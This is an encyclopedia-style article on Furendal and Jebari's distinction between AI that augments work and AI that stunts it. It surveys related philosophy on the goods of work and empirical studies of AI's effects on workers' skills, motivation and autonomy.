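# Markus Furendal and Karim Jebari's "The Future of Work: Augmentation or Stunting?" (2023)

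## The debate about AI and work that the paper entered

*The Future of Work: Augmentation or Stunting?* (2023) is a 22-page article by Markus Furendal and Karim Jebari in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. It asks how artificial intelligence changes what people get out of their jobs when they continue to work alongside it. Furendal is a political scientist at Stockholm University. His 2020 dissertation defended an individual duty to contribute to a just society, and he has since written on how the benefits and burdens of AI should be distributed. Jebari received a doctorate in philosophy from Stockholm's Royal Institute of Technology in 2014 and studies how technology affects the human condition. He works at the Institute for Futures Studies, where Furendal also has a post.

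Furendal and Jebari observe that discussions of AI and employment often focus on two scenarios. In labor replacement, machines take over work that people did, while in labor enabling, people stay employed and machines make them more productive. For example, a hospital replaces labor if it buys software to read its X-rays and lets its radiologists go, but enables labor if it keeps them and gives them software that flags suspicious scans.

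The usual view favors AI that enables workers over AI that replaces them, because replacement could bring mass unemployment. The philosopher Lucas Scripter (2026) recalls two of the best-known forecasts. Frey and Osborne predicted in 2017 that up to 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, and a 2018 McKinsey report estimated that machines could displace 400 million workers worldwide by 2030, or as many as 800 million at the high end. Given forecasts on that scale, any use of AI that kept people employed looked like the good outcome. Dégallier-Rochat, Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues (2022) expressed this preference in the title of their position paper on industrial robotics, *Human augmentation, not replacement*. They use "augmentation" to mean the opposite of replacement, while Furendal and Jebari use it more narrowly, for only some of the cases in which machines make workers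 more productive.

Some people also favor enabling because they regard work as meaningful. In *Envisioning the Future of Work*, Spencer (2026) attributes this view to mainstream economists, who hope that labor and technology will complement each other, and contrasts them with a "post-work" camp that wants to leave paid work behind. In an earlier article, *AI, automation and the lightening of work*, Spencer finds the same belief in the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, and complains that it draws attention away from the case for shorter hours. People who want others to work because work is good for them may not notice that this commits them to caring what jobs are like once the machines arrive, as well as whether there are enough jobs to avoid unemployment. To judge what the jobs are like, they need an account of what work gives people besides pay.

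### What work gives besides pay

The phrase "the goods of work" comes from the political philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog (2016), in *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)*. They use it to mean benefits that money cannot buy and that people enjoy mostly or only in the context of work, and they identify four of them.

Excellence covers both developing a skill and what a person accomplishes with it, such as a sound judgment or a well-made table. It concerns the relation between a worker and what she does, regardless of what others think of it. Gheaus and Herzog draw here on a long tradition of workplace psychology, including Hackman and Oldham's Job Characteristics Model from the 1970s, which links varied skills, whole tasks and feedback to higher satisfaction and motivation.

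Social contribution is the good of doing something useful for others. It takes no rare talent, since garbage collectors, for example, keep a society running. Community is the experience of doing things together with people on relatively free and equal terms. Heavy competition, micromanagement, and hierarchies that rest on sheer power can each destroy it. The last good, social recognition, is the regard of others, which people often earn through the other goods or through a high salary.

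In practice these goods tend to occur together, but Gheaus and Herzog give cases in which someone has some without the others. A lonely gravedigger clearly contributes to society but has no sense of excellence, community or recognition. The young Marx, wrestling with hard ideas, had excellence but little of the other three. A team of insurance brokers could invent a product that treats customers fairly, do it well and enjoy each other's company, yet get no recognition because the public distrusts insurers. In their own summary of the goods of work, Furendal and Jebari name excellence, community and contribution as examples but leave out recognition.

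People want many things from their jobs that nobody thinks justice requires, such as a nice view. For Gheaus and Herzog, a good of work becomes a matter of justice if it meets two conditions. Very many people must want it as a part of a good life for which they would accept no substitute, and money must be unable to buy it. An employer can pay to replace clothes that a job ruins, but no payment makes up for a job that leaves a worker no chance, at work or after it, to become good at anything. Gheaus and Herzog also make the mildly objective claim that these goods, at least when a person desires them, make that person's life go better.

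Gheaus and Herzog then argue that most adults cannot avoid paid work, which takes up much of their waking life. Excellence takes years of sustained effort, and someone with a full-time job and small children can hardly find time for that in the evenings. Hobby clubs and civic associations can provide community, but only to people with free time. So people whose jobs lack the goods of work often miss out on them altogether. Gheaus and Herzog's central claim is therefore that a just labor market must not take away people's ability to realize these goods either in their jobs or elsewhere. They also claim, more controversially, that as long as work leaves so little free time, the distribution of chances to realize these goods within jobs is itself a question of justice. They accept that much shorter hours, or a basic income that let people leave the labor market, would weaken the case considerably.

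Defenders of free markets will answer that workers already have a choice, since someone who values community can take a friendlier job at lower pay. Gheaus and Herzog reply that the worst-paid jobs often offer the least of work's other benefits too, and that a worker with a mortgage and a family cannot easily leave when her job changes. This matters for AI because employers typically introduce new software into jobs that people already hold.

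Work also has bads, which Gheaus and Herzog divide into two kinds. Some are the absence of a good, as when a job is so repetitive that nobody could develop a skill in it. Others damage something that people value apart from work, such as their health, free time or freedom from domination. The bads on Furendal and Jebari's list (injury, poorer physical and mental health, loss of autonomy, privacy and dignity) are of the second kind. A machine could therefore make a job worse without affecting the goods of work, for instance by tracking a skilled worker's every movement.

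### Meaningful work, feelings and flourishing

Gheaus and Herzog present their list as a way to unpack the older, vaguer term "meaningful work", though they do not say which combination of goods makes a job meaningful. Santiago Mejia (2023) complains in *The Normative and Cultural Dimension of Work* that most other research on meaningful work has focused mainly on the individual worker's subjective experience, and has neglected the shared institutions and cultural aspirations on which a sense of meaning usually depends.

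In *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2020), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that work is meaningful only if the workplace's output and the worker's own tasks are both valuable and the worker sees them as valuable. They follow the philosopher Susan Wolf, for whom a meaningful life combines activities a person is passionate about with value that others can recognize. They give the example of two financial traders who perform much the same tasks and find them equally satisfying, but one channels investment into healthcare in poor countries and the other facilitates illegal arms deals. Danaher and Nyholm deny that the traders' work is equally meaningful, as it would be if meaning were a feeling.

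Which view one takes greatly affects how one judges technology, because people get used to their circumstances. A new recruit who has only ever followed instructions on a screen may report that she is content, and a satisfaction survey will not show that she never had the chance to learn a skill. On Gheaus and Herzog's account, that missed chance matters, provided she wants to be good at something.

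That proviso also separates them from fuller theories of human flourishing, which start from what is good for human beings as such. Samuel Clark takes this approach in *Good Work*. He argues that work can be central to self-development but can also deeply threaten flourishing, so we should ask which kinds of work are good for people, much as we ask about diet. Gheaus and Herzog also draw on Aristotle's tradition, but they justify this by saying that many people share its ideals, so readers who reject Aristotle can still accept their account.

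Others would list the goods of work differently. *Good Work: The Importance of Caring About Making a Social Contribution* objects that Gheaus and Herzog underrate contribution, because in most cases people will want the other goods from work only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* summarizes Smids, Nyholm and Berkers's five goods of meaningful work, which overlap with Gheaus and Herzog's on purpose, relationships, skill and recognition, but add autonomy. Gheaus and Herzog deliberately leave autonomy out because they see it as a general good that work should not undermine, with no special connection to why people want to work. The disagreement over autonomy is mostly about how to classify it, since an algorithm that dictates a worker's every step counts against a job under either account.

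### Harm to people who still have work

Before Furendal and Jebari wrote, philosophers had already argued that technology can leave people in work and still make them worse off. Michele Loi (2015), in *Technological unemployment and human disenhancement*, took his key term from bioethics, where the debate over "enhancement" concerns drugs and other means of improving people. Disenhancement is the reverse, a worsening of people's abilities and expectations through technology, and Loi thought that ordinary office computing could cause it. Danaher, in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), set the argument out in steps:

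1. A technology disenhances people if it reduces normal human capacities, or if it lowers the chances that their lives go well.
2. Automation polarizes work. It pushes some people into highly skilled, abstract jobs and most people into lower-skilled, less rewarding ones.
3. People in lower-skilled or lower-paid jobs lose some of their normal capacities, and their lives become less likely to go well.
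4. Automation at work therefore leads to disenhancement.

Step 1 combines two definitions from the enhancement debate, a "functional" one that measures people against a norm of human ability and a "welfarist" one based only on how well their lives go. The evidence for step 2 comes largely from the economist David Autor. Computers took over routine tasks, including the rule-based office work that had sustained much of the middle class. Manual jobs that need fine movement, such as cleaning or picking fruit, were harder to automate, as were abstract jobs that need analysis and invention. There are fewer abstract jobs than manual ones, partly because they take long training and partly because each abstract worker can serve a larger market with a computer's help. Loi saw that this undermined a standard defense of machines, that they free people from dull, hazardous and closely supervised labor,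 because more people might now end up doing such labor.

Step 2 is out of date because it describes the software of 2015, and analysis and writing are no longer beyond automation. Loi's reasoning could still hold if displaced workers end up in worse jobs, but the mechanism would differ. On step 3, Danaher points out that Loi promises to show disenhancement in both senses but argues only for the welfarist one; a clerk who becomes a fruit picker may even gain physical ability. Step 3 also conflates low pay with poor work. A basic income, which Loi discusses as a remedy, would help with the pay but would not improve the job itself.

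In Loi's account, workers stay employed, but mostly in different jobs. Danaher and Nyholm, by contrast, discuss what they call collaborative displacement, in which a machine takes over some of the tasks behind a product and people keep their jobs by working with the machine. This is roughly labor enabling described task by task. Danaher and Nyholm worry that such workers may lose the chance to achieve anything, a loss they call an achievement gap.

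Danaher and Nyholm argue that how much of an achievement something is depends on four variables: the value of the output, the extent to which the person caused it by more than luck, the effort or dedication it took, and how voluntary the commitment was. They then consider the ways people can work with machines. Workers who maintain the machines are causally important to the product but stay in the background, like a touring musician's road crew. Workers who follow a machine's orders, such as Amazon warehouse pickers walking a route planned by an algorithm, keep the legwork but lose the creative part of the task. Supervisors fare best because they still design and direct, but even they can lose something. For example, the programmers of AlphaGo, the system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did not find its winning moves. Danaher and Nyholm conclude that in most of these cases automation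 lowers the value of what workers contribute, reduces the effort or dedication required, and weakens the causal link between workers and the result. They put little weight on voluntariness, which economic necessity compromises anyway.

The point about effort is the weakest. An Uber driver no longer has to search for passengers or plan a route, but may drive longer hours and work harder for good ratings. Danaher and Nyholm answer that extra toil adds nothing to an achievement if it is arbitrary or goes into less valuable tasks. Yet they grant that finding an easier way to the same result can itself be an achievement, and that an opera would be no less of an achievement if Mozart wrote it with little effort. So workers who are spared effort do not necessarily achieve less. The causal point is stronger, though its strength depends on what the worker did before. A taxi driver who knew the city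 by heart loses more to navigation software than a warehouse picker who used to work from a printed list.

*Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to Danaher and Nyholm in the same journal, shares their concern about automation and meaningful work but argues that the idea of a "gap" is conceptually ambiguous. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes a weak thesis, that automation may create achievement gaps, from a strong one, that it may bring a loss on balance. Danaher and Nyholm's examples support the weak thesis well. To support the strong one, the two would also have to count the achievements that new tasks make possible, but they mostly presume that these will go to a small elite.

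Danaher and Nyholm sketch some remedies. Workers in a furniture factory could finish machine-made tables with carvings of their own design. Firms could treat output as a team's achievement, or people could look for achievement in sports, art and family projects, though Gheaus and Herzog's point about time still applies there unless working hours fall. Employers could also accept the loss and offer more autonomy, training or camaraderie in exchange. Danaher and Nyholm doubt that this would satisfy someone whose remaining task is to staple paper, and they expect automation to bring fewer colleagues and more surveillance. Such exchanges are also doubtful if, as Gheaus and Herzog assume, values are plural, because it is then less plausible that a gain in one kind of benefit cancels a loss in another. If they are right, when a machine takes away a worker's craft but gives her better company, no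 single total can show whether her job improved.

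## How the paper separates augmentation from stunting, and how it was received

Furendal and Jebari object to the usual preference for labor enabling because the term covers two different outcomes. The reconstruction below spells out the brief argument in their abstract and adds two premises, steps 2 and 3, that the abstract leaves implicit.

1. In the labor-enabling scenario, people stay in work and cooperation with machines makes them more productive.
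2. Productivity measures how much workers produce for the time they put in, and leaves out what the work is like for them.
3. What the work is like for them also matters, because work has goods and bads besides pay.
4. Productivity can rise in a way that promotes the goods of work.
5. Productivity can also rise in a way that reduces the goods of work, increases its bads, or both.
6. The labor-enabling scenario therefore covers two outcomes of opposite value to workers, and knowing that a technology enables labor does not tell us which of them to expect.

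Steps 4 and 5 are claims about what can happen, so one clear case of each is enough to support them. How often each happens is a separate empirical question. One can also accept the conclusion and still prefer enabling to replacement, since a worker may reasonably think a stunted job is better than no job.

Augmentation requires that productivity and the goods of work both rise, and stunting requires that productivity rise while the goods fall "and/or" the bads increase. Read literally, some cases fit neither definition. Suppose a mechanical lifting frame spares warehouse workers' backs and speeds them up, but leaves the job as dull and solitary as before. It reduces a bad without promoting any good, so it is not augmentation, although most people would call it an improvement. The definition of augmentation could naturally be widened to include such cases. Both terms also require higher productivity,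 so software that makes a job miserable without increasing output does not count as stunting.

### One job, two tools

In an invented example of the distinction, a claims handler at an insurance company settles ten household claims a day. Her employer can buy either of two AI tools at the same price, and each would raise that number to fifteen. The "adviser" finds the relevant policy clauses and similar past claims, checks her arithmetic, and leaves the decision to her. The "dispatcher" makes the decision and gives her a timed list of steps for carrying it out, such as requesting a specific document or reading a set script to the claimant.

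| | Adviser | Dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Excellence | She judges claims herself and gets better at hard ones | She gets faster at following steps |
| Community | She discusses odd cases with colleagues | She has little reason to talk to them |
| Contribution | Claimants get their money, partly through her judgment | Claimants get their money, and it is hard to say what she added |
| Injury | No difference | No difference |
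| Health | Hard decisions take up more of her day, which may be tiring | She works against a clock all day |
| Autonomy | She chooses the order and the outcome | The tool sets both |
| Privacy | The company sees her decisions, as before | The company sees every pause |
| Dignity | Her manager asks why she decided as she did | Her manager asks why she was slow |

A productivity statistic would show the same 50 percent gain for both tools. On Furendal and Jebari's definitions, the adviser augments the handler's work if it gives her more chance to use her judgment than she had before, and the dispatcher stunts it if she used to decide claims herself. The adviser is not better in every respect, since a day of nothing but difficult claims could wear her out. Contribution is the hardest aspect to judge. If it means the benefit to claimants, the two tools contribute equally because output is equal.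 They differ only if contribution means what the handler herself adds, which is close to Danaher and Nyholm's point about the causal link between workers and results.

Huseynova (2024), in *Addressing Deskilling as a Result of Human-AI Augmentation in the Workplace*, reports a similar case from interviews with eight people who work on AI or study it. A technology journalist imagined a graphic designer who has spent years learning illustration and typography, and whom companies now hire to fix details in AI-generated images. The designer still has work, but has lost most of the skilled part of it.

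Another interviewee, an AI strategist at a Canadian bank, offered a scheme for deciding which tasks to hand over to machines. Machines do tasks that are long but easy, such as data entry, and assist with tasks that are short but hard, such as writing a detailed project proposal or building a financial model. People keep the rest, including short and easy tasks, which can give them quick wins. The scheme sorts tasks only by time and effort, so it leaves out what employees learn by doing them. A consultant added that better tools deskill people more, because someone who no longer has to read whole documents gets no practice at it. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but they suggest how a manager could stunt people's work unintentionally by looking for ways to save time.

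### Hard cases

A tool can meet the definitions of both augmentation and stunting. For example, a headset might coach an apprentice welder through difficult joints and also send her manager a recording of everything she looks at. She learns faster but loses privacy. Such cases are probably common. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a scoping review of the dangers of workplace AI, warns that tools that extend workers' abilities may please both workers and employers but still reduce workers' autonomy and connection to others.

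It seems better to apply "augmentation" and "stunting" to a tool's particular effects than to the tool as a whole. The headset augments the welder's work by teaching her and stunts it by exposing her to constant observation. Separating these effects gives no overall verdict, but it is more useful to anyone who can change the tool, because the coaching would work just as well if the recording never reached the manager. An overall verdict is also hard to define. If augmentation could not increase any of the bads, a tool that taught people a great deal and slightly strained their eyes would not qualify, and weighing the gains against the losses may be impossible if values are as plural as Gheaus and Herzog assume.

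A tool can also augment one person's work and stunt another's. Dégallier-Rochat and colleagues cite studies warning that manufacturing could split its workforce into people with the skills to control the technology and a "cyberproletariat" who serve it. The definitions do not specify whose goods count. If we add up the effects across a factory, large gains for a few engineers could hide losses for everyone on the line. Gheaus and Herzog's concern with justice suggests assessing the effects on each worker separately, then asking who loses. That question is pressing if, as the philosopher Brett Karlan fears, AI undercuts achievement most among people who are already disadvantaged.

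The choice of baseline matters even more. "Promotes", "reduces" and "increases" are comparative words, and the abstract does not specify what to compare a job with. Suppose the claims handler used to spend her days copying figures from one form to another. The dispatcher might give her a little more variety and more contact with claimants, and so count as augmentation compared with her old job. But it stunts her work compared with the adviser, which her employer could have bought for the same money. "Stunting" fits this second comparison better, since a stunted tree has grown less than it could have, while "reduces opportunities" fits the first.

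Both baselines have problems. If we compare the new job with the old one, a tool passes more easily the worse the old job was, and the comparison means little for recruits who never held that job. If we compare the new job with the best feasible design, nearly every tool stunts someone a little, and we have to decide what is feasible and who should pay for it. Still, an employer choosing what to buy needs to compare the available designs. Smids, Berkers and colleagues (2024) argue in *Employers have a Duty of Beneficence to Design for Meaningful Work* that employers who introduce AI have a duty to design for meaningful work, and use logistics warehouses as their case study. An employer who checked only that jobs were no worse than last year would hardly fulfill that duty.

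A tool's effects on workers can also change over time. One of Huseynova's interviewees described a tool that JPMorgan Chase introduced to help human resources managers predict how job candidates would perform. The managers worked with it for a year, partly to reduce bias in its predictions. The bank then fully automated the assessment of candidates and laid off some of the managers. In the first year this was labor enabling, and perhaps even augmentation, since the managers had a new and demanding task, but their work on the tool helped make them replaceable.

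### Whether automation can add achievements

The achievement gaps that Danaher and Nyholm describe overlap with stunting, because a worker who can no longer achieve anything has lost much of the good of excellence. Scripter replies that automation can also create achievements, and describes two ways this happens.

Scripter uses the term "achievement spread" for cases where a machine takes over a subordinate task and so lets more people, including less skilled ones, do better at the larger aim that the task serves. He takes his example from the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who predicted that diagnostic software would give doctors everywhere the precision of the best hospitals. Specialists in New York or Boston might lose their advantage in diagnosing cancer, while a physician in rural West Virginia could save patients who would otherwise have died. Scripter concedes that losing a difficult skill is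 a real loss. But we would be unlikely to praise a brilliant diagnostician whose patients all died soon afterwards, because diagnosis is valuable for helping to heal people.

Scripter thinks healing remains an achievement when doctors use diagnostic software, because the rest of their work stays hard. He agrees that it might well stop being one if a technology let ordinary people cure any illness with a touch of the finger. He therefore expects spread mainly where the automated task is subordinate, the tasks around it remain challenging, and one person's success takes nothing away from another's. The second condition is the fragile one, since it fails if software takes over the surrounding tasks too, and Scripter limits his claim about medicine to the near and middle term.

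Spread also separates the two sides of excellence, skill and accomplishment. The rural physician accomplishes more with the software but may never learn to diagnose well without it, so it promotes her excellence in one way and may reduce it in the other.

The other possibility is an achievement swap, in which automation frees time for different tasks that offer their own achievements. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had taken over difficult, onerous calculations and left more time for the conceptual side of modeling, "so it feels like a win". Similarly, once cash machines handed out the money, bank tellers could spend more time giving customers support and financial guidance.

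A swap depends on who controls the time that the machine saves. Academic economists largely decide how to spend the time they save. A clinic could fill a doctor's spare minutes with more patients, which would raise her productivity again but give her no new kind of achievement. Scripter treats whether spread and swaps will outweigh the gaps as an empirical question.

His later work *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (2026) gives a further reason to doubt that swaps make up for what workers lose. Responding to writers who say that people without jobs can find meaning elsewhere, he argues that the activities that give a person's life meaning grow out of that person's history, so some losses have no substitute even when good alternatives exist. He is writing about unemployment, but the same could be true of a radiologist who keeps her job but no longer reads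 scans, which she trained for years to do. A swap could then leave a profession with as many achievements as before but make its older members worse off.

Scripter also thinks that Danaher and Nyholm misdescribe the Amazon warehouse. In his view, choosing a route between the shelves was never much of an achievement, and pickers who follow a scanner can still achieve things. The philosopher Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as something difficult that a person competently brings about, and the work remains physically hard. Some warehouses even hold "power hour" challenges. Scripter worries instead that pickers lose control over their own movements while managers track their pace and can fire them for falling behind. He calls this an autonomy gap, which occurs when a technology reduces people's control over some of their activities or subjects them to new monitoring backed by sanctions.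 The choice of term affects the remedy, because a manager who believes that pickers lack achievement may give out awards and leave the scanners and quotas as they are.

Furendal and Jebari can account for this because they list reductions in autonomy and privacy as bads. If the scanner raised output, it stunted the picker's work whether or not she had any achievement to lose. Stunting is therefore a broader category than the achievement gap, and it fits warehouse work better. But because it is so broad, calling a job stunted doesn't by itself tell a manager what to fix.

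Parmer (2023), in *Meaningful Work and Achievement in Increasingly Automated Workplaces*, doubts that achievement is the best measure. Parmer finds that automation is better assessed with a "practice view", on which work is especially meaningful when it takes the form of an open-ended practice. Teaching is a plausible example, since a teacher can keep improving for decades without ever finishing. The two measures agree about the claims handler, because she has a practice to get better at with the adviser but only a list of steps to follow with the dispatcher.

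### Who has taken up the distinction

Published responses to Furendal and Jebari's paper, including criticism, are hard to find. Scripter's two articles and Huseynova's paper develop related ideas about how AI affects the quality or meaning of work, but none of them cites it. Scripter submitted the earlier article in September 2023, the year Furendal and Jebari's paper came out, so he may not have seen it. This is a small sample, and other authors may well cite the paper.

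The paper's vocabulary has not become standard. Huseynova argues that augmentation can deskill workers and erode their satisfaction, but she uses the word to mean the opposite of replacement, as Dégallier-Rochat and colleagues do. In Furendal and Jebari's terms, the cases she describes are stunting, the opposite of augmentation. Two researchers could therefore agree about the graphic designer's case but seem to disagree because they use "augmentation" differently.

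A more recent definition of augmentation does include the worker's interests. In *When Does AI Augment Work?*, Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) set six conditions: lasting net value, meaningful human control, accountability and recovery, learning, career pathways, and job purpose. They apply these to entire workflows because, they argue, studies of what AI can automate today miss how working with it changes the nature of work. The conditions on learning and careers cover harms that take years to appear, such as when a tool helps this year's staff but leaves next year's trainees with nothing to practice on. If a tool must meet all six conditions, the welder's headset might fail for lack of human control, however much it taught her. That rule would settle the mixed cases, but it would treat a tool that fails one condition the same as a tool that fails all six.

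In *The Future of the Philosophy of Work* (2024), Furendal, Brouwer and van der Deijl survey philosophical research on the future of work, focusing on equality and justice. They trace current interest in the subject to advanced AI and the experience of the COVID-19 pandemic, and divide the field into four debates: the value of work, distributive justice, productive justice (roughly, what people owe one another by way of work), and the reform of institutions. The distinction between augmentation and stunting fits most naturally into the debate about the value of work, but it becomes a matter of distributive justice when a tool augments some people's work and stunts other people's.

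Furendal and Jebari close with the distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory, or between asking what a just society would be like and asking what to do in the society we have. The same distinction applies to the baseline problem. An insurer under pressure from cheaper rivals may sincerely regard the dispatcher as the best tool it can afford, while in a fairer economy the adviser, or something better than either, might be feasible for everyone.

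## Evidence on whether AI augments or stunts workers

Economists, doctors and psychologists have studied how AI affects people who keep their jobs, mostly by measuring output, skill or mood. To apply their results to Furendal and Jebari's distinction between augmenting and stunting, one has to decide which benefit or harm of work each measurement represents.

### Customer support

The best evidence of augmentation comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a US software company. The company gave some of them a tool built on the language model GPT-3, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The tool suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore, and linked to relevant documents. Because agents got the tool at different times, the economists could compare each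 agent's progress with that of colleagues who did not have it. The tool raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 percent on average, and by 36 percent among the least skilled fifth. The most skilled fifth had no significant gain in output, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

Those figures concern productivity, while the evidence on excellence comes from outages of the tool. During outages, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, and the advantage grew with exposure. The advantage appeared among agents who had followed the tool's suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that agents had learned something lasting. The evidence is thin, however, because outages were rare and the estimates are noisy. The economists could also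 see only how long these chats took, not whether they solved the customer's problem, and an agent can become quicker without getting better at diagnosis.

The tool also seems to have reduced one of the job's bads, abuse from customers. Customers often swear at support agents or type at them in capitals, which is an affront to the agents' dignity. With the tool, the tone of customers' messages improved by half a standard deviation, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter. Agents with less than six months in the job were about 40 percent less likely to leave. The last figure is weaker evidence because the company may have favored agents it expected to stay when deciding who got the tool.

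The tool may have mildly stunted the best agents. The developer had given their chats extra weight in training it, so they had little to learn from it. Yet they followed its suggestions more and more, possibly because accepting an adequate reply was easier than writing a better one. Newer agents could also lose some of their gains. Managers told the economists that companies commonly raise performance targets when too many agents meet them.

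*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. AI improved agents' interactions with customers but not how well they resolved the underlying problems, and it disrupted the work of top performers.

### Learning a skill

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning more directly. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a Python library, a package of ready-made code, that none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17 percent difference, but it is about 15 percentage points. Anthropic,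 the AI company whose fellowship program supported the research, puts the average scores at about 50 percent with AI and 65 percent without.

This was a loss of excellence but not quite stunting in Furendal and Jebari's sense, because the AI group was not significantly faster. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. The gain in speed was clearest among four people who let the assistant write all their code. They finished in 19.5 minutes, compared with about 23 for the group without AI, and scored 39 percent on the quiz. Seven others asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent, about the same as the group without AI.

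So the same software could stunt one programmer and leave another no worse off. But these groups are very small, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so people who ask about concepts may simply do well on quizzes whatever tool they have. The programmers also received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as possible, so they had less reason to learn the library than they would in a real job. On the other hand, Shen and Tamkin expect newer AI agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents leave people with less to do.

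Feedback may explain why the support agents who relied most on AI learned the most, while the programmers who relied on it entirely learned little. A support agent who sends suggested replies sees how customers react many times a week, whereas a programmer who pastes in working code learns only that it runs. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers without AI typically ran into three errors, and those with AI only one. Shen and Tamkin suspect that fixing errors taught people much of what the quiz tested. The two studies also define learning differently, and handling a chat quickly takes less understanding than explaining why a program fails.

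### Keeping a skill

Experienced workers, by contrast, risk losing skills they already have. Much of the evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer. A common measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one such growth.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced detection software in late 2021 and switched it on only on certain days. When 19 experienced doctors worked without the software, their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 percent in the three months before it arrived (795 examinations) to 22.4 percent in the three months after (648 examinations).

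AI may not have caused the drop in detection. Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully. The detection rate with the software on was also only 25.3 percent, no better than doctors had managed before they had it. If the software helps at all, something else was probably lowering detection whether or not it was on. Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently, suggesting that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of such software because doctors in the comparison groups had already grown worse at working without it.

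A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers measured how often a doctor found a polyp at least five millimeters across.

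| | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly from the first phase to the last after adjustment for differences between patients. The less experienced doctors were more productive while they had the software, but there is no sign that using it improved or reduced their skill. It could still have had a small effect. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the group's additional practice, over a year's worth by then, could have hidden a loss of skill.

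The two studies may also be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it entirely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish doctors had become less attentive but had kept their skill. That would be a less serious loss of excellence for them, but just as serious for a patient with a missed growth. There is still very little evidence of deskilling in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it only in the Polish study.

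### Motivation and satisfaction

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments with 3,562 people, reported in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*. Participants did office tasks, such as drafting an email or a performance review, with or without generative AI. The AI improved their work, but the improvement did not carry over to later tasks they did alone. According to Fortune (2025), people who moved from a task with ChatGPT to one without it reported an 11 percent fall in intrinsic motivation (the wish to do something for its own sake) and a 20 percent rise in boredom.

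Furendal and Jebari do not include boredom in their list of bads. The result is most relevant to excellence, because people rarely become good at something they don't want to do. But the drop came when people went back to working without AI, so it may be a contrast effect. Writing an email probably feels duller just after a machine has written one for you. An employee who always has the tool would never make that switch. The participants were also not doing their own jobs.

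Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, compared three ways of working with AI on a 1,000-word piece of creative writing. In one, the AI led the whole process, from ideas to editing, and people mostly accepted or rejected what it produced. The resulting stories were worse and more alike, and satisfaction was lower. All three ways took about equally long, so at least on this task, reducing people to approvers did not make them more productive. One creative task is weak evidence about routine work, where people may be glad to hand over the drafting.

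### Pace and monitoring in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon's British warehouses look more like stunting. For *Fairwork Amazon Report 2024*, Ustek Spilda, Brittain and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 workers, visited two sites, and spoke with managers and union organizers. In the most automated warehouses, robots carry shelves to workers who stand in one place. A 2008 article they cite put the pace of this arrangement at about 600 items an hour, compared with 200 to 400 in a typical warehouse with conveyors.

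Software sets a target pace, known as "the rate", for workers who handle goods, and managers use other software to track their performance. Workers who fall behind may face coaching or discipline. One worker, who did not really know how the software calculated her rate, said the robots "don't give you a chance to breathe sometimes". Workers also described losing control over decisions that govern their day. These are the losses of autonomy and privacy that worried Scripter. The pace may also harm workers' health.

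Ustek Spilda and colleagues acknowledge that the robots did bring one clear benefit, which is that workers walk much less. Amazon says that automating the hardest and most repetitive tasks reduces physical and mental stress, and that it has 50 percent fewer injuries than other British retail and logistics businesses. The injury figure is Amazon's own, and because it compares Amazon with other firms, it doesn't show whether injuries fell when the robots arrived.

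Twenty-two interviews cannot show how common these complaints are, and a dispute over pay and union recognition during the research may have influenced what people said. But the interviews help separate the effects of different technologies. The robots reduce how much people have to walk, while the targets and tracking put them under pressure, and Amazon could relax the targets and keep the robots.

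### What the studies leave out

Researchers have studied some goods and bads of work far more than others. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, the scoping review of workplace AI, counts 52 pieces of primary research on stress, fatigue and the intensification of work, but only nine on the loss of skills and six on the loss of human connection at work. None of its 14 hazard categories covers losing the chance to contribute to society. The counts cannot show whether stunting is more common than augmentation, because the reviewers excluded publications that dealt only with benefits to workers.

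The individual studies have the same gap. The support agents already worked alone, so they had little community for the tool to strengthen or weaken. Detection rates roughly measure what patients gain from an examination. But a doctor may feel that she contributed less if she found a growth because software drew a box around it, and nobody asked the Polish or Norwegian doctors about this.

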